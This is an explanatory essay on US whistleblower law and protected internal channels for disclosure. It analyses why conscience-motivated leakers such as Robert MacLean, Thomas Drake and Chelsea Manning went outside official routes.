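# Conscience-motivated leakers and protected internal channels for disclosure

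## Leaks, whistleblowing and protected channels

Whistleblowing is the reporting of suspected wrongdoing or danger, usually by someone who learned of it at work. It is lawful when the report goes to a recipient named in law, such as an inspector general (an office inside a US government agency that receives and investigates complaints). A leak is a disclosure to someone with no authority to receive the material, most often a journalist. The two overlap when someone leaks to report wrongdoing. American officials tend to define whistleblowing more narrowly. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (DeVine 2019), a report for the US Congress, reserves the word for lawful disclosures to authorised recipients.

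A conscience-motivated leaker discloses secret material without authority for a stated moral or political reason, rather than for money or under coercion. Two well-known American examples are Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks in 2010, and Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee who gave National Security Agency (NSA) documents to journalists in 2013. Organisations whose staff hold valuable secrets, which now include companies that develop AI, have a practical reason to understand why such people leak when official channels exist.

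### One concern, three routes

The case of Robert MacLean shows how much depends on who receives a disclosure. MacLean, a federal air marshal (an armed officer who travels on passenger flights), took the same concern to three places. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals on a possible plot to hijack airliners. Two days later, it sent them a text message cancelling every assignment that needed an overnight stay, to save money (Liptak, 2015, *Justices Rule Dismissal of Air Marshal Unlawful*). The cancellation ran until 9 August. It would have left long cross-country flights, the ones thought most vulnerable, without marshals for more than ten days (D'Isidoro, 2014, *Protecting Whistleblowers and Secrets in the Intelligence Community*).

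MacLean first complained to his superiors, who said a budget shortfall required the cuts. He then went to the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security, where an agent told him nothing could be done. Both were internal channels, which keep a disclosure within the organisation or its authorised overseers. Finally, he contacted a reporter for MSNBC. Members of Congress joined the criticism that followed the story, and the TSA reversed the order within hours. Senator Barbara Boxer publicly thanked the still-anonymous air marshal who had come forward.

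When the TSA identified MacLean, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information. He argued that his contact with the reporter was a protected disclosure under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the general law for federal employees. A protected disclosure is one the law forbids punishing because of who made it, what it was about and who received it. The Act does not protect public disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but only a TSA regulation prohibited this one. In January 2015 the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that a regulation does not count as "law" for this purpose (SCOTUSblog, *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*). A disclosure to the press could therefore break an agency's secrecy rules and still be protected.

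That result does not apply to classified documents. *National Security Whistleblowers* (Fisher, 2005) quotes a further exception in the Act for information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs. If the text message had been properly classified, MacLean could still have taken it to the inspector general, but he would have lost his case over disclosing it to the reporter.

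### The four parts of a protected channel

The rules for a protected channel have to specify which people and subjects it covers, who may receive a report, and what remedy a person can obtain after reprisal. Reprisal means punishment for the report, such as dismissal, demotion or the loss of a security clearance.

The general Act covers most of the civil service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that it protects current and former employees and applicants who disclose information they reasonably believe shows that officials broke a law or regulation, abused their authority, or were guilty of gross mismanagement or gross waste. It also protects those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Permitted recipients include supervisors, inspectors general and, within the limits that MacLean's case tested,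 the press. An employee who suffers reprisal can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent investigator, and then take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. The board can restore the employee to the position they would have held and award back pay and damages. An employee who loses there can appeal to a federal court.

Legal protection may be worth little if it excludes the employee, the subject of the complaint or the recipient, or if it provides no remedy. An NSA analyst with evidence of an obvious crime has no protection under the general Act, because it does not cover NSA staff. An employee whom the Act does cover is still unprotected if the complaint falls outside the listed subjects, and sending a valid complaint to the wrong recipient can end in dismissal or prison. Without a remedy, the employee is allowed to speak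 but has no defence against a supervisor who retaliates.

Two authorised recipients heard MacLean, and neither changed anything. Even if a law against reprisal makes reporting safe, it cannot make the recipient act, and an employee deciding whether to trust a channel will probably care about both. The remedy was also slow, as the Supreme Court ruled more than eleven years after the text message.

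### Wrongdoing and policy disagreement

Most whistleblower laws exclude policy disagreement, meaning objections to lawful, properly made decisions. This is because governments and companies constantly make choices that some of their staff think foolish, and a law that treated each objection as a report of wrongdoing would give every employee a way to reopen those choices. According to DeVine, the exclusion for intelligence staff covers differences over policy, strategy, analysis, and funding or collection priorities, unless there is a reasonable concern about legality or constitutionality.

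The line is hardest to draw when lawyers, a court or a board have approved the disputed act. Suppose an employee objects to a surveillance programme that a secret court has authorised. An objection that the court misread the constitution concerns legality and may qualify, but the employee will have to persuade an inspector general that the doubt is reasonable even though judges have already rejected it. If the employee accepts that the programme is legal but still thinks it wrong, most channels offer no help. D'Isidoro argues that an inspector general might have treated a complaint from Snowden about authorised surveillance as a mere difference of opinion. The same difficulty arises in a company whose board has approved a product that an engineer considers reckless. Large, deliberate practices commonly have approval from the top, and they are often the ones people object to on grounds of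 conscience.

A channel can reduce the problem by accepting disclosures about more than violations of law. MacLean was, on one view, disputing a budget decision that the TSA was entitled to make. A channel limited to violations of law would have excluded him, but the general Act also covers substantial and specific dangers to public safety, so he did not need to show that the decision was illegal.

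### American law before 2012

In the United States, the main criminal risk for someone who gives classified documents to a journalist is prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act punishes anyone who wilfully passes information relating to the national defence to a person not entitled to receive it. People act "wilfully" if they know that the act is unlawful, whatever their motive, and the Act contains no defence for disclosures that serve the public interest. A judge may take a good motive into account at sentencing, after the leaker has been convicted. Perry (2014), in *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, found that none of the whistleblower measures for intelligence staff protected them from criminal liability for disclosures to the media.

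Employment law also disregards motive, but there the employee benefits. Since a 2012 amendment, a disclosure that otherwise qualifies under the general Act keeps its protection whatever the employee's motive, so a resentful employee with good evidence keeps the job. An employee who leaks a classified file can go to prison even if the motive was selfless.

Intelligence staff could not use the general Act. The U.S. Code (2010) excluded the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the NSA, two other named agencies and any others the President might add. Members of the armed forces, including Manning, came under a separate military statute.

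Congress tried to fill part of this gap with the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Lawmakers had concluded that fear of reprisal was deterring intelligence employees from reporting, and that the congressional intelligence committees might be missing information they needed for oversight. The Act gave employees of the agencies and their contractors a way to report to those committees. Despite its name, it did not explicitly ban reprisal or provide a way to obtain a remedy. Under the Act, an employee who suffered reprisal could only report it to the committees through the same procedure. A 2010 law created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community and banned reprisal for complaints to that office, but DeVine describes its provisions as general, with no guidance on how agencies should apply them. Presidential Policy Directive 19 introduced more specific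 protections in October 2012.

### The urgent-concern procedure

The 1998 Act covers only an "urgent concern", which can be any of three things. The first is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. The second is a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning such an activity, or deliberately withholding such a fact from Congress. The third is reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. The definition expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

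The steps below follow the version in the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, which Congress re-enacted in 2022. The main sequence matches the one Perry described in 2014. All deadlines are in calendar days.

| Step | Deadline | Who can stop or slow the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The employee reports to an inspector general. At the NSA and three other defence agencies, the agency's own inspector general may receive the report and pass it to the Defense Department's inspector general. | 7 days to pass it on | The agency's inspector general, by delay |
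| The inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and notifies the agency head. | 14 days | The inspector general, by finding it not credible or passing on an inaccurate version |
| The agency head forwards the complaint to the intelligence committees, with any comments. | 7 days | The agency head, by declining to forward it |
| If the inspector general found the complaint not credible or misreported it, the employee may contact the committees directly. | None | The agency head, whose directions on secure contact the employee must first obtain and follow |

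The inspector general must also tell the employee about each action within three days of taking it. No court can review what the inspector general or the agency head does under the procedure.

An employee whose complaint has been rejected can still take it to Congress, but must first send the agency head a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The head of the organisation that the complaint is about therefore learns of it in advance and controls how the employee contacts the committees, with no deadline for giving directions. Under the current text, a head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, but the head decides whether a conflict exists. The inspector general sends a returned complaint to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a defence agency, also to the Secretary of Defense.

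Perry and DeVine both describe the inspector general as forwarding only credible complaints. The current wording appears to be broader, requiring the inspector general to send the agency head the complaint and notice of the credibility decision even when the complaint is found not credible. It is less clear whether the agency head must then inform Congress.

For many years the law also did not specify who decides whether a credible complaint is an urgent concern, which gave the executive branch another opportunity to stop one. The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that a complaint about the President's telephone call with a foreign leader did not qualify and need not go to Congress. A March 2022 amendment made the inspector general the only executive branch official who can make that decision. A December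 2022 amendment changed the first part of the definition. The problem must still concern an intelligence activity, but it must now be a matter of national security, whereas before it had to involve classified information. The definition still excludes policy differences.

The process can be too slow even when everyone cooperates. The credibility review and the agency head's step can together take 21 days, and the initial hand-over at a defence agency may add seven more. D'Isidoro asks what would happen if an intelligence employee learned, as MacLean did, that an agency was about to suspend protection against a serious threat for ten days. The suspension could end before Congress heard of it.

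### Do credible channels prevent leaks?

D'Isidoro proposes letting employees send a complaint to the intelligence committees and the inspector general at the same time. He expects this to make disclosure to the media less likely, because an employee who knows that Congress has the complaint may feel less need to go elsewhere. The broader claim that credible channels reduce conscience-motivated leaks is a reasonable conjecture. It fits the case of MacLean, who went to a supervisor, then an inspector general, then a reporter, but D'Isidoro gives no data on how often a faster route would stop a leak.

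Fear of reprisal clearly discourages reporting. Senator Carl Levin, who sponsored the general Act, cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which 70 per cent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse did not report it. Between the two surveys, the share who gave fear of reprisal as the reason for not reporting rose from 20 to 37 per cent. These figures support the case for protection, but they provide little evidence about leaks. People who distrust a channel may usually stay silent rather than leak, in which case a better channel would bring many more internal reports but only slightly fewer disclosures to journalists.

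A rival explanation is that many leakers want something no internal channel can provide. Snowden said the public needed to decide whether the surveillance programmes were right or wrong. A confidential hearing before an intelligence committee, however quick and safe, would not have let it do so. The same holds for someone who wants a lawful policy abandoned and thinks only public pressure will achieve this. On this account, a good channel would divert from leaking the people who want a particular abuse corrected, but have little effect on those who want a public debate.

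Personal grievance is another possible motive. An employee who is in conflict with a manager or was passed over for promotion may already want to disclose something out of resentment, and then find a moral reason to do it. Protection from reprisal would do little for such a person, but a fair way to settle workplace disputes might help. Grievance and conscience are hard to separate, because an employee who reports wrongdoing and meets with hostility will soon have a grievance too. Whether the grievance came before or after the report then matters more than whether the employee is angry.

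The order of events also helps test the other explanations. If weak channels cause leaks, leakers should often have tried to report internally first, or have had specific reasons to expect punishment or inaction. If leakers want publicity, they should bypass even a working channel that covers them. Neither pattern is conclusive, since someone who wants publicity may complain internally first to build a record, and someone who never complained may have watched a colleague suffer for it. The channel's successes are also much harder to count than its failures, because an employee whose complaint an inspector general resolves has no reason to leak, and the complaint may remain classified.

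## Thomas Drake and the NSA complaint of 2002

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped government auditors investigate a complaint about one of the agency's largest programmes. He later talked to a newspaper about the programme, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. His supporters believe that helping the auditors made him a target. The officials who investigated his treatment concluded that he lost his clearance and job only because of his contact with the newspaper.

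### The complaint about Trailblazer

The dispute goes back to 1996, when Edward Loomis, an NSA systems designer, and his team were adapting the agency's collection of communications to digital networks, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). Loomis developed a system called ThinThread with the mathematician William Binney and the analyst Kirk Wiebe. Diane Roark, who worked for the House Intelligence Committee, helped ThinThread get funding. The NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, preferred Trailblazer, a larger system that relied mostly on commercial technology.

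Eddington (2017), in *Whistleblower Retaliation*, puts ThinThread's cost at $3 million and Trailblazer's at more than $1 billion. Eddington, a former congressional aide who sides with the complainants, also writes that Hayden threatened to discipline ThinThread's developers for lobbying Congress. Hayden, in a memoir passage that the Cato Institute reproduces, described Trailblazer as more like a venture capital fund than a single programme, but conceded that some of the criticism was fair.

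Hayden ended ThinThread in the weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its three developers retired at the end of October. According to Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*, they feared that the agency was turning their technology on Americans. They tried for months, without success, to interest the congressional inquiry into the attacks. In September 2002 they and Roark complained to the Defense Department inspector general's hotline for fraud, waste and abuse.

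The resulting audit, the DoD Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), lists their allegations. They said that Trailblazer had wasted money and that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and altered studies. Redactions hide most of a fourth allegation. The legible allegations concern how the NSA bought and built its systems, not surveillance of Americans.

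Some later accounts give a different impression. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) describes Drake as having used proper channels to expose civil-liberties violations. Drake told Kimball (2014), in *Protecting whistleblowers*, that he had objected to both Trailblazer's cost and its lack of privacy protections. The difference matters when comparing Drake with Snowden, because an inspector general could not easily have dismissed a complaint about waste as a policy disagreement.

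The complainants had left the NSA, so the auditors needed someone inside it. Drake had joined in 2001 and become responsible for what remained of ThinThread. Between January 2003 and December 2004 he gave the auditors test reports and emails, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, a later inquiry into his treatment. He testified that he openly visited their temporary office at NSA headquarters about 12 times. He also told Kimball that he had taken his concerns to his supervisor and to the congressional intelligence committees.

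### What the auditors found

The auditors reported in December 2004, but their findings stayed secret until June 2011, when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted copy. POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* quotes the two main conclusions. The first was that the NSA was spending inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available to its analysts. The second was that Trailblazer might be less capable in the long term and "will take longer and cost significantly more to develop". An outside study that the auditors cite had already called Trailblazer "poorly executed" in July 2001.

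NSA managers rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. The director replied that leading cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and that he was confident in the agency's actions. Many of the NSA and contractor personnel the auditors interviewed asked them to withhold their names for fear of reprisal.

One of Drake's lawyers wrote in Daily Kos that the audit completely vindicated the complainants and that ThinThread had been ready to deploy before the 2001 attacks. The audit supports the complainants more strongly on Trailblazer than on ThinThread. It reproduces a March 2002 NSA assessment in which the assessors found no technical issue that would rule ThinThread out, but found no programme plan, very little documentation and too few people with the right skills. They warned that these gaps put successful deployment at serious risk.

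The inspector general, unlike the one in MacLean's case, investigated the complaint and largely agreed with it. The NSA nevertheless kept Trailblazer going. *The Untold Story of the NSA Whistleblowers* (Shorrock, 2013) reports that the agency cancelled the programme in 2006.

### The press contact and the prosecution

By Drake's account, his managers had meanwhile begun to sideline him. They changed his job, cut his responsibilities and eventually reorganised his section, which left him with what he called a "paper title". He told Kimball that he went to the Baltimore Sun only when he felt the official channels had failed.

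The Sun published a series of articles about the NSA in 2006, and at least one drew on material the government had released. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, lists a January story based on a declassified report in which the NSA's inspector general criticised "inadequate management and oversight" of Trailblazer's contractors.

POGO links Drake's prosecution to a wider hunt for whoever had told the New York Times about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. According to Eddington, the FBI investigated Drake and all four complainants over the Sun articles. It carried out searches in 2007, including one of Drake's home on 28 November. Prosecutors charged only Drake, but Shorrock writes that investigators falsely accused Binney, Wiebe and Loomis of leaking and that the three men endured years of legal harassment.

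Drake agreed to an FBI interview. He admitted giving the reporter unclassified information and information marked for official use only, and acknowledged that some of what he passed on might have been classified. Eddington maintains that none of it was, and no court decided the point. The NSA suspended Drake's access to secret material on the day of the search and put him on paid leave the next day. In April 2008 it moved to revoke his clearance and dismiss him, and he resigned two days later.

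A grand jury indicted Drake in April 2010 on ten felony counts. FAS's *Drake to Ask for Probation at Sentencing Hearing* (2011) summarises the counts as alleging that he mishandled classified information, obstructed justice and made false statements, all of which he denied. The Espionage Act counts were for possessing national defence documents, not for giving them to the reporter.

In June 2011, on the eve of the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding the authorised use of a government computer, and on 15 July the court sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. Judge Richard Bennett called the government's handling of the case "unconscionable", according to FAS's *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011). Almost four years had passed since the search, and much of his anger concerned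 delay, as Ifrah Law's *Judge Delivers Rebuke to Prosecutors in Sentencing NSA Official* (2011) describes.

J. William Leonard, a former head of the government office that oversees classification, filed a complaint alleging that officials had wrongly classified a document used to indict Drake. Aftergood (2013) reports in *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* that Leonard's former office dismissed the complaint.

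### John Crane's allegations

John Crane was an assistant inspector general at the Defense Department, responsible for protecting whistleblowers, until his office fired him in 2013. In May 2016 he publicly accused senior colleagues of retaliating against whistleblowers, destroying records and altering audits, according to Government Executive (2016). Two of his claims directly concern Drake.

Crane alleged that officials in the inspector general's office had illegally given the names of Drake and the complainants to FBI agents who were investigating a leak. Boing Boing's *What the NSA's assault on whistleblowers taught Snowden* (2016) quotes a book by the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that explains why Crane suspected this. The indictment closely resembled the confidential testimony Drake had given to Crane's staff, so Crane inferred that someone had shared the testimony as well as Drake's name.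 The resemblance justifies an inquiry but does not prove that anyone shared the testimony.

Crane's other claim concerned records of Drake's cooperation, which Drake's defence lawyers had requested during the criminal case. The South China Morning Post reports that the Justice Department told the judge that most of the paper copies had been destroyed under "a standard document destruction policy". In the Washington Examiner's *Claim*, however, Crane said that Henry Shelley, the inspector general's chief lawyer, had described the destruction as inadvertent. Crane said he had warned Shelley that it could expose the office to an accusation of obstructing a criminal investigation.

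In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel found enough substance in the allegation about records to refer it to the Justice Department's inspector general. The inspector general reported in April 2018 that "all records supporting the audit were preserved" and that staff had lawfully destroyed only duplicates and unrelated papers, according to the National Archives (2018).

Special Counsel Henry Kerner accepted the findings in September 2018 and closed the case, as Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018) reports. His reviewers had been concerned about whether staff followed proper procedures for preserving documents, but he concluded that the office had corrected its earlier misstatements about the destruction. Shelley said the outcome vindicated him, while Crane accused the reviewers of "shielding IG misconduct".

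The official answer on the records is therefore clear, though Crane rejects it. But the Justice Department review examined whether staff had destroyed audit documents, and its published conclusions do not resolve the separate allegation that someone identified Drake or the complainants to the FBI.

### Did the complaint make Drake a target?

Prosecutors did not charge Drake for making the complaint, and his supporters draw a less direct link between it and his prosecution. According to POGO, most of the Espionage Act counts involved documents connected to his work with the auditors. His lawyers argued in December 2010 that the charges rested "in part, or entirely" on information he had given the inspector general. If they were right, his cooperation with the audit helped prosecutors build their case. But an official who had kept copies of his audit papers would have had them when the FBI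 came, regardless of who had directed the agents to him.

The investigation of all five people is similarly ambiguous. Someone may have given the FBI a list of those behind the complaint. But the Sun had written about Trailblazer's failures, and ThinThread's developers had openly fought Hayden over the two programmes in Congress, so a leak inquiry would probably have considered them without help from the inspector general.

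The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed a reprisal complaint for Drake in December 2010. The inspector general's office declined to investigate during the prosecution and began the only official inquiry into reprisal in March 2012. Its investigators agreed that Drake had made protected disclosures to the auditors, but they found no reprisal. The officials who had suspended his access, put him on leave and proposed his dismissal testified that they had not known of those disclosures and had acted on the inquiries into his press contact.

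If that testimony is true, those managers did not punish Drake for helping the auditors, but the testimony does not explain how he first came under suspicion. The DoD Inspector General's investigators reported that NSA security staff had identified him while looking into the Sun articles. This contradicts Crane's theory, but it comes from the office Crane was accusing.

The investigators also declined to examine the changes to Drake's duties in 2004 and 2005, because too much time had passed. This was a serious omission, since those changes were the best test of whether the NSA had punished him for cooperating. They came before the Sun articles, so the press contact is a poor explanation for them. Drake later told Kimball that the reprisal unit had agreed with him, but the written report accepts only that his disclosures were protected.

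### Where the channel failed

On paper, the internal channel covered Drake's complaint. The general whistleblower Act excluded him, but the inspector general's office could examine his treatment under the Inspector General Act of 1978. Gross waste was a proper subject for a complaint, and the auditors were authorised to receive it, whereas nothing classified could lawfully go to the Baltimore Sun.

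The remedy clearly failed. Under the civil service law, neither the courts nor the Merit Systems Protection Board could review the loss of a security clearance, and Drake told Kimball that he had no way to sue. He could only ask for an investigation by the same inspector general's office that his lawyers believed had supplied evidence against him. That office began its inquiry more than four years after he lost his access. It then rejected his claim without telling his lawyers, who learned of the result almost a year later through a public records request, according to the South China Morning Post's *Whistleblowers lack protection from US spy agencies, lawyer says*.

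The complainants had even less to gain from employment protection. Binney, Wiebe and Loomis had already retired, and a ban on dismissal or demotion does not protect anyone from an FBI investigation. They needed confidentiality, and the hotline notice printed in the audit promised that "the identity of each writer and caller is fully protected". If Crane's allegation about the names is correct, the office that received the complaint failed them as badly as the remedy, but no published finding establishes that it did.

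Whistleblowers also had no reliable place to take complaints about the Pentagon inspector general's office itself. In October 2017, Crane learned that conflicting laws prevented the Office of Special Counsel from taking his own case further, according to Government Executive's *A Whistleblower’s Case Against Pentagon IG Stalls in Interagency Stalemate* (2017). When Kerner closed the records case a year later, he said it had helped prompt work on a new framework for handling allegations against inspectors general.

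With a stronger channel, Drake could have complained to an independent reviewer about his shrinking duties in 2005, before the Sun articles, and had a real chance of getting them restored. That might have kept him from going to the press, if he went because the channels had failed him. But it might not have been enough, since the NSA was still building Trailblazer and the audit that supported him was secret. Drake told Kimball that people who saw what had happened to him would stay silent, but Snowden, who was well aware of Drake's case according to The Intercept, went to journalists.

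## Chelsea Manning's attempts to raise concerns

In early 2010 Chelsea Manning was a 22-year-old army specialist (a junior enlisted rank) who analysed intelligence about militias at a base near Baghdad. Between February and April she sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. During that period she raised one concern with officers on duty, who by her account told her to drop it.

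Most of the evidence about that attempt comes from Manning herself. On 28 February 2013, with no plea bargain, she pleaded guilty to ten of the 22 counts, nine of them in a reduced form. She read aloud her *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (Manning, 2013), which describes each disclosure, to the military judge who had to decide whether to accept the plea. *Transcript*, by the journalist Alexa O'Brien (2013), records the questioning that followed. None of the ten counts concerned the detainee papers, and the judge, Colonel Denise Lind, explained that prosecutors could not use anything Manning said that day to prove the remaining charges. There was therefore little reason at trial to test her account of what the officers told her.

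### The 15 detainees

On 27 February 2010 a battalion under Manning's brigade reported that the Iraqi Federal Police had detained 15 people for printing "anti-Iraqi literature". On 2 March an operations officer told her to find out who these "bad guys" were and how much the arrests mattered to the police. She found that none of the 15 had any previous link to militias or suspected terrorists.

A few hours later Manning received photographs from the scene, which the battalion had sent to the wrong officer. One was sharp enough to show the printed text. She enlarged it, laminated it and took it to the brigade's interpreter, who produced a rough English translation in about half an hour. The pamphlet was a scholarly critique of the Prime Minister, Nouri al-Maliki, that described corruption in his cabinet and how it harmed the Iraqi people.

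Manning took this discovery in person to the officer in charge of the brigade's operations centre and the senior sergeant on duty. The officer and a colleague who overheard them replied that they no longer needed or wanted the information. They told her to "drop it" and to help the police find more of the print shops. She returned to the analysts' secure room and complained to them and to the sergeant in charge of her section. Some sympathised, she told the court, but nobody wanted to do anything.

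Manning believed that if she went on identifying Maliki's opponents, the police would arrest and very likely torture them. Iraq was to hold an election on 7 March, and she hoped that press coverage before the vote would stop the crackdown. On 4 March she copied the battalion's report, the photographs, the pamphlet and the translation to a disc, and she sent them to WikiLeaks the next day. Her contact there, whom she took to be the site's founder Julian Assange or someone close to him, wanted more information to confirm the story. She tried to supply it, but WikiLeaks never published the papers, and neither the leak nor the earlier complaint helped the 15 detainees.

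The upload came at most three days after the officers' answer. In her statement, Manning does not mention approaching the brigade's commander, an inspector general or a member of Congress in that time.

A year later, in a New York Times article written from prison, Manning said she had reported her finding to "the officer in command in eastern Baghdad", but in court she had said it was the officer in charge of the operations centre. The court version is more precise and places the refusal much lower in the hierarchy. If it is right, the commanders who could have overruled that officer may never have heard about the pamphlet.

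### Where the episode falls in the sequence

The dates in Manning's own statement and plea show that she began leaking before the officers' refusal, so the refusal cannot be what turned her into a leaker. A reader of the 2014 article could easily think it was, because the article opens with the detainees.

| Sent to WikiLeaks (2010) | Material | Manning's stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Army incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, known as the war logs | The public did not know the reality of either war |
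| 15 February | One diplomatic cable about Iceland's dispute over failed banks | Two larger countries were bullying Iceland, and the United States would not help |
| About 21 February | Video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad, with rules of engagement | The crew's conduct, and the military's failure to give Reuters the video |
| 5 March | Papers on the 15 detainees | Iraqi police were arresting political opponents with American help |
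| 8 March | Assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and an army report on WikiLeaks | The United States was holding people it knew to be innocent or unimportant |
| 22 March | Two documents from an intelligence agency | Their contents upset her, but she did not describe them in open court |
| 10 April | The main collection of diplomatic cables | Secret deals between governments |
| About 11 April | Files on a 2009 airstrike in Farah province, Afghanistan | The public did not know how the civilians there had died |

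Manning had already sent the war logs, the Iceland cable and the helicopter video when she walked into the operations centre, so a better answer from the officers could not have prevented those disclosures. It might have prevented the leak of the Guantánamo detainee assessments, and perhaps the next leak. She had come across the assessments in 2009 without thinking much of them. She told Lind that the arrests had made her look into detentions more generally, which led her back to them.

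The link to the diplomatic cables is weaker. Manning said that in late March her WikiLeaks contact became busy preparing the helicopter video for publication and talked to her less. With only work to distract her, she read more and more cables and came to think the public should see them.

### The approaches to newspapers

Manning first downloaded the war logs as a backup, because the army's computers in Iraq often crashed, and kept the labelled disc openly in the analysts' conference room. On 8 January, before going on leave, she made her own copy, which she carried home to the United States on a camera's memory card.

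While on leave, Manning visited her boyfriend near Boston and asked him what he would do with documents he thought the public needed. The question confused him, and she dropped the subject. She then stayed at her aunt's house in Maryland during a blizzard and decided there to offer the material to an American newspaper.

Her first choice was the Washington Post, where she spoke by phone for about five minutes to a woman who said she was a reporter. The woman told her that the paper might be interested, but that senior editors would decide only after seeing the material. Manning felt that the woman did not take her seriously. She considered going to the Post's office, but told Lind that she had been too nervous. She also called the New York Times, reached an answering machine for news tips, and left her email address and Skype number, but nobody replied. She thought of walking into Politico's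 office too, but the snow made travel difficult.

Manning's remaining option was WikiLeaks, which she had followed since November 2009, when it published about 500,000 pager messages from 11 September 2001. She had joined its online chats in January. An army counter-intelligence report treated the site as a threat, but her research persuaded her that it resembled a press agency and exposed illegal activity and corruption. She doubted whether it would publish the logs, or whether American media would notice if it did, but she judged it the best outlet within her reach. Her leave was running out and the storm had cut off her aunt's internet connection, so she uploaded the files from a bookshop in Rockville, Maryland. She suggested in an accompanying note that WikiLeaks hold them for 90 to 180 days to protect the source.

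She had not tried to raise her concerns through official channels before she approached the newspapers. She told Lind that even before leaving Iraq she had known she would probably give the logs to a news organisation. The newspapers' indifference therefore helps explain her choice of WikiLeaks, but not her decision to leak.

### What a soldier could lawfully have done

After the operations centre turned her away, Manning could have taken the pamphlet to the brigade's chief intelligence officer and then to its commander. She could also have gone outside the brigade to an inspector general or a member of Congress. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 gave soldiers some protection on each of these routes.

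Under the US Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* (2009), as in force on 1 February 2010, nobody could stop a soldier from contacting a member of Congress or an inspector general, or punish the soldier for it by dismissal, demotion or another unfavourable personnel action. This protection applied whatever the subject, so a soldier could write to a senator simply to oppose a war. The Act was broader on this point than the urgent-concern procedure for intelligence staff.

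For reports to military investigators or the chain of command, the subject did matter. The soldier had to reasonably believe that the report was evidence of much the same kinds of wrongdoing that the general whistleblower Act lists, such as a violation of law or an abuse of authority. American soldiers helping a foreign police unit round up peaceful critics would plausibly have been at least one of these.

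Under the Act, a soldier who suffered reprisal could complain to an inspector general and ask a military records board to reverse the punishment, but could not sue. Congress later strengthened the Act, but only for reprisals on or after 26 December 2013, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Enhancements to Military and DoW Nonappropriated Fund Employee Whistleblower Protections*.

Concerns involving classified material were harder to report, because the right to contact Congress or an inspector general under the US Code did not cover any "communication that is unlawful". An inspector general with the right clearance could lawfully read secret reports in a secure room or on the military's secret network, so Manning could have shown one the battalion's report. Reporting to Congress was more difficult, because a soldier who posted a disc of secret files to a senator's office would probably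 have broken the rules on handling them and lost the Act's protection. It was safer to send an unclassified letter that described the concern in general terms and asked for a secure meeting. However, the Act provided no procedure for arranging such a meeting, and the urgent-concern procedure was meant for staff of the intelligence agencies and their contractors, not for an analyst in an army brigade.

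Lind asked Manning whether she could claim necessity, a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent imminent harm when no other course is open. Manning said she could not, because she had had "a lot of alternatives". She said she could have asked the chain of command how to release information, gone to the army's public affairs office, or used the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. She conceded she had tried none of them. She also mentioned "other avenues", but the transcript does not record her naming an inspector general or Congress. The alternatives she named were ways to get documents published, whereas an inspector general's job would have been to investigate what the documents described.

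### Which concerns a channel could have resolved

The detainee case suited an internal channel best because it involved identifiable people, a recent event and a question that an American commander could settle. An inspector general could not have ordered the Iraqi police to free anyone, but the brigade could have stopped helping them find print shops. Manning also had some evidence. She had the translated pamphlet and, as she later wrote, had seen reports that detainees were often tortured or even killed.

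Time was the main obstacle. Manning received the assignment five days before the election, and an inspector general's inquiry was unlikely to have finished by then. But a call from an inspector general to the brigade commander might have been enough, because she first needed someone senior to reconsider an order.

The helicopter video shows an American crew killing a group of people in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees, and then firing on a van whose driver had stopped to help a wounded man. There were children in the van. Analysts and officers in Manning's section had watched the video and argued over whether the second attack broke the rules of engagement. Manning stayed out of the argument and looked up the incident. She learned that Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act. The military had replied that it could not say when it would consider the request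 and that the video might no longer exist. But a fellow analyst had found it on a shared drive.

An inspector general could have examined both the attack and the handling of Reuters' request. Examining the attack might have changed little, because the army had already investigated it in 2007 and cleared the crew. Examining the request was more promising. Manning believed the video was secret when she sent it, but prosecutors told the court that a later review had found it unclassified. An honest search and a prompt review might therefore have given Reuters the video lawfully. Manning had first planned to give it to Reuters' London office after her tour, but she changed her mind when WikiLeaks published the Iceland cable within hours of receiving it.

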